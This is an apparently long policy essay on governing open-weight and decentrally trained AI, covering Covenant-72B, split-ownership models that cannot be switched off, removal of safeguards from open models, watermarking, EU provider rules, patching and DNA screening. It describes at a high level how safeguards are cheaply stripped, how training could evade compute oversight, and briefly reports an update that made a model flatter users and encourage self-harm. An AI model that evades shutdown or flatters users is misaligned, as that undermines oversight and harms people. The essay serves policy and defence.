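In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. It also found that compute for such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, these projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

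Decentralised training runs do not seem to have grown 20-fold again in 2026, which would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B was no larger than the runs Epoch AI had already counted, and Pluralis's runs since then have been much smaller. If frontier training has meanwhile grown fivefold again, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold. One slow year is weak evidence that the trend has ended, because there are so few projects that a single large one could restore it.

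The networks may also be slower than Epoch AI thought. It put the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The numbers in Covenant AI's own report imply a much lower speed. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and together they processed about 200 million tokens in roughly 21 minutes, which gives

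6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) / 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

or less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. Perhaps Epoch AI measured something different, such as everything the network's chips could do at their peak.

Epoch AI looked at two older projects to estimate how large networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin pays its participants, and they have built about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, but that such networks are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

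In training compute, Covenant-72B is much closer to the best open-weight models than to the closed frontier. If GLM-5.2 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, it took about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 15 times as much as Covenant-72B. At the speed calculated above, Covenant AI's network would need more than three years for such a run, but a network about 14 times larger could do it in three months. The best open models would have improved by then, but a network training over the internet could plausibly produce a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within a few years, especially as developers learn to get more from the same compute.

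### Who controls the networks

A network can be open to strangers and still have a very powerful organiser. In Covenant AI's method, a program called a validator checks each participant's updates by testing whether the model predicts text better after applying them. It also compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helps catch participants who copy others' work. In each round, the validator accepts updates from up to 20 participants, and the network rewards them for contributing.

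Participants did not need Covenant AI's permission to join, but the company designed the model and chose the data. During the run, it changed the training schedule because fewer people than expected had taken part, and it later adjusted another setting when progress slowed. The company also did the fine-tuning afterwards. The participants supplied computing power, and there is little sign that they decided anything about the model.

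| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the code | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Who admits participants | The organiser | The organiser | Anyone may join, and the validator selects updates | Pluralis runs the project and invites outsiders |
| Who pays them | Unclear | Unclear | The Bittensor network | Unclear |
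| Who holds the weights during training | Every site | Every site | Every participant | Participants hold parts |
| Who publishes them | Prime Intellect | The Psyche Foundation | Covenant AI, under an Apache licence | Unclear |

Pluralis's run was even less decentralised. The company's dashboard for the 8-billion-parameter model showed that Pluralis operated 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. The chips worked at about half the efficiency of a centralised reference system. Pluralis says that people can apply to help plan future runs, so outsiders may get more influence later.

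Bittensor, the blockchain network that rewarded Covenant AI's participants, issues its own token, TAO. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network despite its promise of decentralisation, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. The price of TAO fell 15%. Covenant AI alleged that Steeves had suspended its token payments and sold tokens to pressure it. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

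It is hard to tell who was right. Participants later began reviving Covenant AI's parts of the network from its open-source code, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. If that is accurate, a regulator could no longer stop the network with an order to Covenant AI. But restarting the software is much easier than planning and finishing a large training run, and the revived network does not seem to have produced a model comparable to Covenant-72B.

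### Applying the five tests

The tests used earlier for Meta and BigScience give different results depending on whether a company still coordinates the network. The last column describes a hypothetical network with no coordinator. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, although some start-ups aimed for this.

| Test | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Network with no coordinator |
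| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal person | Covenant AI | Pluralis | None |
| Assets | Those of a start-up | Those of a start-up | Only what each participant owns |
| Someone able to stop the release | Covenant AI before training, but nobody for certain afterwards | Probably Pluralis | Nobody |
| Known training site | No, though participants exchanged data through one storage provider | Partly, since Pluralis ran most of the chips | No |
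| Jurisdiction | The company's home country for the company, many possible countries for participants | The same | Wherever each participant is |

Covenant-72B did badly on the most important test for open weights, which is whether the developer can still decide against release. Every participant needed a full copy of the model to take part, so at least 70 participants had some version of the weights before Covenant AI officially published any. If the company had discovered a dangerous capability near the end of training, it could have cancelled the official release, but any participant could still have uploaded a copy. Starting a training run on a network that anyone can join, and that gives each participant the whole model, is therefore close to deciding to publish the weights.

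A rule for such networks therefore has to apply before training starts. The organiser can estimate the compute in advance even if it doesn't know who will take part. Covenant AI coordinated the run and released the model under its own name, so in the EU it would probably count as the provider, and the Commission could question it as it could Meta.

If nobody coordinated the run, officials would have to approach the participants or the companies they depended on. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large American internet company, which could presumably have cut off their access. A network could move to another provider, but if a run has no storage for several weeks, participants who expect to be paid will leave.

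### Rules that assume large data centres

A legal threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP can cover a model trained over the internet, because training compute counts the same wherever the chips are. Decentralised training is a bigger problem for rules that rely on finding a large data centre or on a cloud company noticing a very large customer. In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that decentralised training could make compute thresholds brittle for this reason.

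Researchers have also studied whether a developer could use scattered hardware to avoid oversight. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, using forensic accounting, and setting thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Kryś and colleagues add identity checks on cloud customers, workload monitoring, and mechanisms built into the chips. They warn that work on identity checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly.

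An open network that wants strangers to contribute has to advertise, publish its software and report on the progress of the run. Regulators can read the same information, so they are more likely to have trouble finding someone to obey an order than detecting the training. A developer that wants secrecy would have to choose its participants carefully, which would make it more like an in-house developer with several sites.

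After a large model is trained, most people who want to run it at scale still have to rent chips, and officials can approach the data centre's owner. Kryś and colleagues point out that this last point of intervention could disappear if a network also ran models across its participants' computers.

### Why the effects may be slow to arrive

The most important reason for doubt is the cost of the chips. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. At the rental price used earlier, spending all of it on a single run would have bought only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Paying participants in tokens could bring in much more, as Bitcoin did, but participants would have to believe that the tokens would keep their value, and the 15% fall after one company's departure gives them some reason to doubt that.

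Concentrated ownership makes oversight easier too. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, say that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if the training is spread across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already collect data on how customers use their machines. These larger companies can also use any technical advance that helps small networks, and combine it with faster links and far more chips.

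Opinions about the technical obstacle have shifted. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. In a later article, Epoch AI was much more optimistic about speed and mainly doubted the supply of chips. This seems right given Covenant-72B, whose participants spent about 94.5% of each round computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

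Reinforcement learning could make decentralised training a concern sooner, because it needs fewer exchanges between machines and is becoming a larger part of training. A network might then supply much of the computing for a strong model without doing the pre-training. Regulators probably have time to wait for better evidence before setting rules on frontier pre-training. Rules on later training are needed sooner, and they should cover anyone who substantially improves an open model's dangerous abilities, wherever the chips are.

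### The case for decentralised networks

Supporters mainly want to prevent a few companies from controlling the most powerful AI. A network would let universities, small companies and smaller countries pool their chips and own part of a model that none of them could afford alone. Kryś and colleagues think this could help protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. But ownership in proportion to computing power would still favour whoever had the most chips, and a run in which one company supplies 92% of them does little to spread power.

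Networks might also make better use of private data. A participant could train on its own records and share only the resulting changes to the model, so the records never left its computers. Kryś and colleagues give conversations, car data and security-camera recordings as examples. Training this way would help with data that cannot legally cross a border, but the model might still memorise private details, so participants would need further protection. Covenant-72B was trained on public web text and other prepared datasets, so its training did not test this advantage.

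*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, December 2024) argues that networks could make powerful models safer. It proposes that participants own shares in a model according to how much they contributed to its training. Each would hold only part of the weights, and people would use the model through the network. Long founded Pluralis, which is trying to build such a system.

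If nobody could assemble the complete model, nobody could secretly fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Participants would have to agree on changes, and outsiders could examine the training data and methods. Long also expects developers to race each other less, since they would gain more by training together. This is rather hopeful, because the largest companies still have far more computing power than any network and little reason to share it.

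The rest of the argument depends on keeping the weights impossible to extract. Long sets a demanding standard: copying a usable model should require at least as much compute from a group of participants as training it again. One idea is to regularly change the pieces of the model that participants hold, so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. Tests of this have used models of around a billion parameters or less. Protecting the weights is particularly difficult if one company operates most of the chips, because it may hold all the pieces at once.

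A model with this protection would not be open-weight in the usual sense. It would be closer to a hosted service with many owners, and somebody would still have to decide how to screen harmful requests.

Split ownership also makes the model harder to switch off, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem" and considers the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a model with split ownership would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online to hold all its parts. Those who earned money from it would be reluctant to leave, and new participants could replace any who left.

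Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting bad updates, at considerable expense. This would work only if the network checked updates imperfectly, so any improvement in its defences against ordinary sabotage would also make a dangerous run harder to stop this way. Nor would it prevent people from using a finished model. A network could instead give an identifiable body the power to halt both training and use, but that body would be the kind of central operator that many of these projects want to avoid.

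## What can be done after the weights are public

Suppose a company published a model the size of GLM-5.2 a month ago, after tests found no unacceptable risk. An outside laboratory now shows that, after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the model can build reliable attacks on software that hospitals use. Nobody can recall the copies, but several groups can still make harm less likely.

| Who can act | What they can do | Use they can reach | What escapes them |
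| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Warn others, publish a patched version, change its own hosted service | Its own customers, and owners of copies who choose to update | Anyone who prefers the dangerous version |
| Hosting platforms | Remove the model and its derivatives, or restrict downloads | New downloads from their own sites | Existing copies and other sites |
| Cloud and inference companies | Check customers, screen requests, refuse service | Probably most use of the largest models, and little use of small ones | Private hardware, and companies that do not check |
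| Publishers of derivatives | Withdraw or rebuild their versions | New users of those versions | Copies that other people have made |
| Defenders | Fix flaws, watch for attacks, screen orders for DNA | Attacks on whatever they protect, whichever model the attacker used | Systems that nobody patches |

There seem to be no good measurements of how use of an open model divides between these channels, so the table gives no percentages.

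### The developer

A company can change its own hosted version of a model the same day. OpenAI did this in April 2025, returning to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

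For copies that have already been downloaded, the company can publish a patched version and a warning. It should probably put the new files under the old name, because many programs fetch a model by name and would then get the patch automatically. People who keep their own copy have to replace it themselves.

Many developers may not check where the models they use came from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged for security flaws, such as a file format that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. They found 3,757 of these models, or 22%, in the code of more than 5,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives. The researchers found no checks on a model's origin in the recurring code patterns they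 analysed.

Some of that code may be abandoned, so the figures do not measure how many people saw a warning and ignored it. But these flaws endanger the person who loads the model, and people have even less reason to replace a model that endangers only others.

Attackers would learn from a detailed public notice which model to download, so the company should first warn the makers of the hospital software, the main hosting platforms and the large inference companies in confidence. It should publish a general notice a few days later. It cannot wait much longer, because other people can run the same tests.

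If the company is reluctant to share what it knows, European officials may be able to compel it to. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. According to Stan, the EU can fine a provider just for refusing such a request.

The company can also learn about misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at how people abuse comparable hosted models and monitoring the derivatives that people publish. If customers of the company's own service start asking for help attacking hospital software, people with private copies are probably trying the same thing.

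### Hosting platforms

A platform can delete the model's page or require approval for each download, but either measure affects only new downloads. After a month, most of the people who were eager to have the model already have it, including any attackers who follow new releases. People downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times within days of its publication.

Derivatives are the larger problem. The best evidence on how they spread comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 per original.

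Only 24% of the people who removed models' safeguards also made compressed copies. The largest copier, an account called mradermacher, made 36% of all the copies and takes requests from the public. If someone who removed a model's safeguards deletes the modified model, the compressed copies on other people's accounts stay up.

The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs concludes that the models persist as copies elsewhere. This is likely, but the report does not count how many of the 936 remained available or say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them, so the case is weak evidence about how well removal works.

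Three accounts made 52% of the copies, which suggests that platforms should concentrate on the copiers. At least 1,055 people or groups are removing safeguards, and 61% of them have published only one model, so finding them all would be much harder than asking three busy accounts not to convert a particular dangerous model. This would not halve the supply for long, though, because converting a model takes little skill and someone else could take over.

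Removing the safeguards has also become easier. A free tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, does it with a single command. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month before its release and about 338 a month in the months after. A platform that deletes one uncensored version of the model used to attack hospitals may have to delete another the next day.

Removing a model from a hosting site can still matter for people who want convenience. The researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program with its own library of models that users can install with one command, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications became more common as Ollama matured, several months before Heretic appeared. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that removing a model from the easiest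 library to use would deter casual users more than the number of remaining copies implies.

The researchers classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. They relied on a single pass by GPT-5 and did not check its accuracy against human judgements, so the true share could be quite different. They also left out private repositories and Chinese sites such as ModelScope, where someone could easily re-upload a model removed from Hugging Face.

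Platforms also need a reason to remove a model. They usually cannot say that a derivative breaks the original licence, because most popular licences allow almost anything. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading open-weight models had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences that restricted use. Each platform therefore needs its own rule against dangerous models, and preferably an agreement with other platforms to apply it at the same time.

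### The hardware for the largest models

Running a model requires enough fast memory to hold its weights. A rough estimate in bytes is

M ≈ N × (b / 8) × 1.15

where N is the number of parameters and b the number of bits used to store each one. The 15% is an assumed allowance for working memory, which grows with the length of the text. For GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, this gives

744 × 10⁹ × 1 × 1.15 ≈ 856 gigabytes

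The model uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different parameters. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes seven H200s, which in practice means a server with eight.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H200 chips needed at 4 bits |
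| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 3,450 GB | 1,725 GB | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 856 GB | 428 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 369 GB | 185 GB | 2 |
| A small model | 8 billion | 9 GB | 5 GB | None, since a laptop is enough |

Few people own such servers, but renting eight chips costs $16 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, so most users of the largest models will rent a server or pay a company to run the model for them. Both kinds of provider have some control over the dangerous model, but they have access to different information.

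An inference company runs the model itself and sells the answers. It can stop offering the model, switch to the patched version, or screen requests as the original developer would. These measures could affect a lot of the model's use, because buying answers is so cheap that an attacker who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to buy hardware. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

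A cloud company that rents out whole servers knows who pays and how many chips they use, but it usually cannot tell which model a customer is running. It could find out by inspecting customers' files, but privacy is one of the main reasons customers rent a server instead of using an inference company. It is more realistic to expect the company to verify the identity of customers who rent large servers, and to act quickly when someone reports an attack from one of those servers.

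In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that the companies providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, and that governments should focus on them instead of the weights.

For the largest models, Stout is probably right about where the remaining leverage is, but his own example shows how much customer checks can miss. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily look like ordinary use. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to stop them. A small company that hosts an open model has less reason to look, and a customer it refuses can use the same model through a competitor.

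### Compressed and smaller models

Anyone can reduce the memory a model needs by quantizing it, which means rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 needs about 428 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a few very expensive desktop computers. Quantizing makes a model somewhat less accurate, and each model would need testing to measure how much worse it becomes at hacking.

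Such a desktop would be slow. For each token, it has to read about 40 billion weights of half a byte each, or 20 gigabytes. With memory that delivers 800 gigabytes a second, the desktop can generate at most 40 tokens a second. An attack that required 10 million tokens would take nearly three days at that speed, plus the time to read the results of each step. A patient attacker with one target could accept that. Someone who wanted to attack hundreds of hospitals at once would still need to rent servers, so providers can limit the scale of misuse better than they can prevent misuse altogether.

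Cloud providers have hardly any leverage over the use of small models. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories in its study contained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on laptops and gaming computers. These models are much weaker than GLM-5.2, but developers keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, could already build a reliable attack on a browser. Checks on cloud customers are therefore worth introducing soon, but governments shouldn't expect them to work forever.

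### Watermarks, fingerprints and tests of ancestry

A platform that wants to remove all derivatives of the dangerous model must first recognise them. At present, most uploaders reveal which model they started from. Researchers at 10a Labs could identify the original for all but 6.3% of the repositories they studied. But uploaders have had little reason to hide the original, and they would have more reason if honest labels led to removal.

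Before release, developers can add a watermark, a hidden signal that lets them recognise the model or its text later. They can also add a fingerprint, such as a fixed, odd reply to a secret phrase, to trace models derived from theirs. Even if the developer has added neither, researchers can compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. The assessments in this table follow Casper and colleagues.

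| Method | How it works | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark added while the model writes | Software nudges the choice of words in a pattern that a detector can find | The user switches to other software |
| Text watermark trained into the weights | The model itself produces the pattern | Quantizing, fine-tuning, merging with another model, or deleting some of the weights can make it undetectable |
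| Pattern in the weights | The developer adds tiny secret changes to many weights | Distillation, or several modifications combined |
| Test of ancestry | Statistics show whether two models were trained independently | Mixed ancestry, distillation, or deliberate disguise |

Patterns in the weights can be surprisingly durable, because there are so many weights. In a simple version, the developer adds or subtracts a tiny amount ε from each of n weights, following a secret random sequence of plus and minus signs. To check a suspect model, it multiplies each weight by its secret sign and adds up the results. In an unmarked model the total stays close to zero, but in a marked one it stands out by about

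(ε / σ) × √n

standard deviations, where σ is the typical size of a weight. If ε is a thousandth of σ and the developer marks a billion weights, the signal is about 32 standard deviations above chance. Light fine-tuning changes the weights without regard to the secret signs, so it hardly affects the total. A distilled model has entirely new weights, so the pattern is gone.

A platform could check every repository it hosts for derivatives of one dangerous model, since testing whether two particular models are related takes little compute. For the 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs study, this would take 12,360 comparisons. Mapping the ancestry of all the models on a platform would be much harder. Casper and colleagues warn that it would take millions of comparisons, and comparing every pair of repositories in the 10a Labs study would take about 76 million.

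False matches could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If a test for derivatives wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand, checking all of them would produce about 2,000 false matches, perhaps more than the number of real derivatives. The platform would need a second test, or a person to review each match, before deleting anything.

These tracing methods are mainly useful to platforms and to companies enforcing their licences. They are much less useful for finding an attacker, because the investigator usually needs the weights of the suspect model, or at least a way to query it, and a hacked hospital has neither.

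### Duties of people who modify a model

Some publishers of modified versions will cooperate. A company that fine-tuned the dangerous model to summarise medical letters can withdraw its version and repeat the fine-tuning on the patched model, usually at modest cost. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose will probably do neither unless the law requires it, and so far the law hardly does.

In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission (2025) treats this threshold as an indication of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It does not seem to have revised this test since July 2025. If the person modifying the model cannot find out or estimate the original training compute,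 the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

In this example, someone removes the safeguards from the invented company's model by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens. The table uses the earlier compute estimates for GLM-5.2.

| | Compute | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fine-tuning | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About $67 |
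| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $6.7 million |

The fine-tuning would need 100,000 times more compute to make the person who does it a provider. Even the lowest fixed threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is some 1,400 times the compute the fine-tuning uses. Editing the refusals out directly takes hardly any training, so a person who does that is even further from becoming a provider.

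Someone who removes the safeguards from a dangerous model, but uses too little compute to meet the one-third test, would have a good defence against being treated as a provider under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's own FAQ, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with that test. Because the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on the Act, the Commission could still argue that the test is only indicative and that removing the safeguards clearly changes the model's systemic risk.

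The Commission chose a high threshold so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without much paperwork, which is reasonable for the company with the medical letters. It expected significant changes to a model to require a lot of compute. That is wrong for removing safeguards, which takes little compute. It may be true of adding new abilities, though GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on that.

A modifier who crossed the threshold would have a provider's general duties, but only for the modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would also have the extra duties for such models. The extra duties are the ones that matter for a model stripped of its safeguards, but they almost never apply to the people who remove the safeguards.

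The gap covers businesses as well as hobbyists. Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models, charging $0.20 per million input tokens for one of them. It also commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a well-known maker of such models, and volunteers then made 73 compressed copies. Officials could easily find a company like this, but under the compute test it probably isn't the provider of the modified model. It may have duties under a separate part of the Act for the chatbot or other system it builds around the model.

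A better rule would apply to any model that officials have found dangerous. It would cover anyone who publishes a version with the safeguards deliberately removed, however little compute the removal took. It should cover publication but not possession, because testers need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. Many anonymous uploaders would ignore the rule, but it would give platforms a clear legal reason to delete their files and require companies to stop selling access to these versions.

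Liability for damage is also unsettled. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. To sue whoever stripped the safeguards, the hospital would have to find out which version the attacker used, identify the person behind the account, and probably show that the attacker could not have done the same with another model. Each of these would be hard, so the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter many people.

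### Patching software before attackers have the model

Defenders do not need to know who has the weights. If the hospital installs a fix, the attack fails whether the attacker used a rented server, a laptop or no AI at all. Defenders also get some advance notice, because closed models have usually shown a new hacking skill four to seven months before open ones. In the example, the hospital's suppliers should have started work on a fix when a closed model first built such attacks, well before the open one came out.

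That time has to cover two jobs, since software makers must fix the flaws and users must install the fixes. Suppose, as before, that makers fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, and that users install half of the outstanding fixes every 60 days. The share of flaws closed on users' machines after t days is then

1 − (1 + λt) × e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / 60

After four months, makers have fixed 75% of the flaws, but users are protected against only 40%. After seven months the figures are 91% and 70%. If users installed half of the outstanding fixes every 15 days, they would be protected against 67% after four months, close to the 70% they would otherwise reach after seven. Automatic updates may therefore protect users as much as several more months of delay by the developers of open models. Some hospital equipment cannot take updates, so its owners have to isolate it from the rest of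 the network.

Ordinary security measures should help too. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so success there does not mean a model would succeed against a well-run network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to put basic protections in place and use AI in their defence.

Open models can do some of the work of defending against cyberattacks. Stout thinks models running locally may be the only affordable way to look for phishing and review logs on billions of devices. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has open-sourced automated systems for finding and fixing software flaws that were developed through its AI Cyber Challenge. Software suppliers could run these systems even where their customers, such as small hospitals, could not do so on their own.

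### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, defenders could use the same months to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which many biological attacks would need. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening because a model can explain how to make a virus, but someone still has to supply the material.

Screening works badly if each supplier works alone. Suppose that every supplier catches 95% of dangerous orders, but does not tell the others about them. An attacker who tries ten suppliers has a chance of

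1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of getting at least one order through, if the checks fail independently. A shared list of refused orders would make it risky to try a second supplier. It would also help if governments required every supplier to screen, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Even good screening would miss people who make the DNA themselves or get a dangerous organism from somewhere else.

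Özcan and colleagues also want agencies that specialise in particular threats to exchange information with AI safety and security institutes. They mention the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who already review new technologies, and NATO's cyber defence centre. If an institute found a dangerous capability in a closed model, it could then tell the people responsible for screening or patching which weakness to work on first, before an open model has the same capability.
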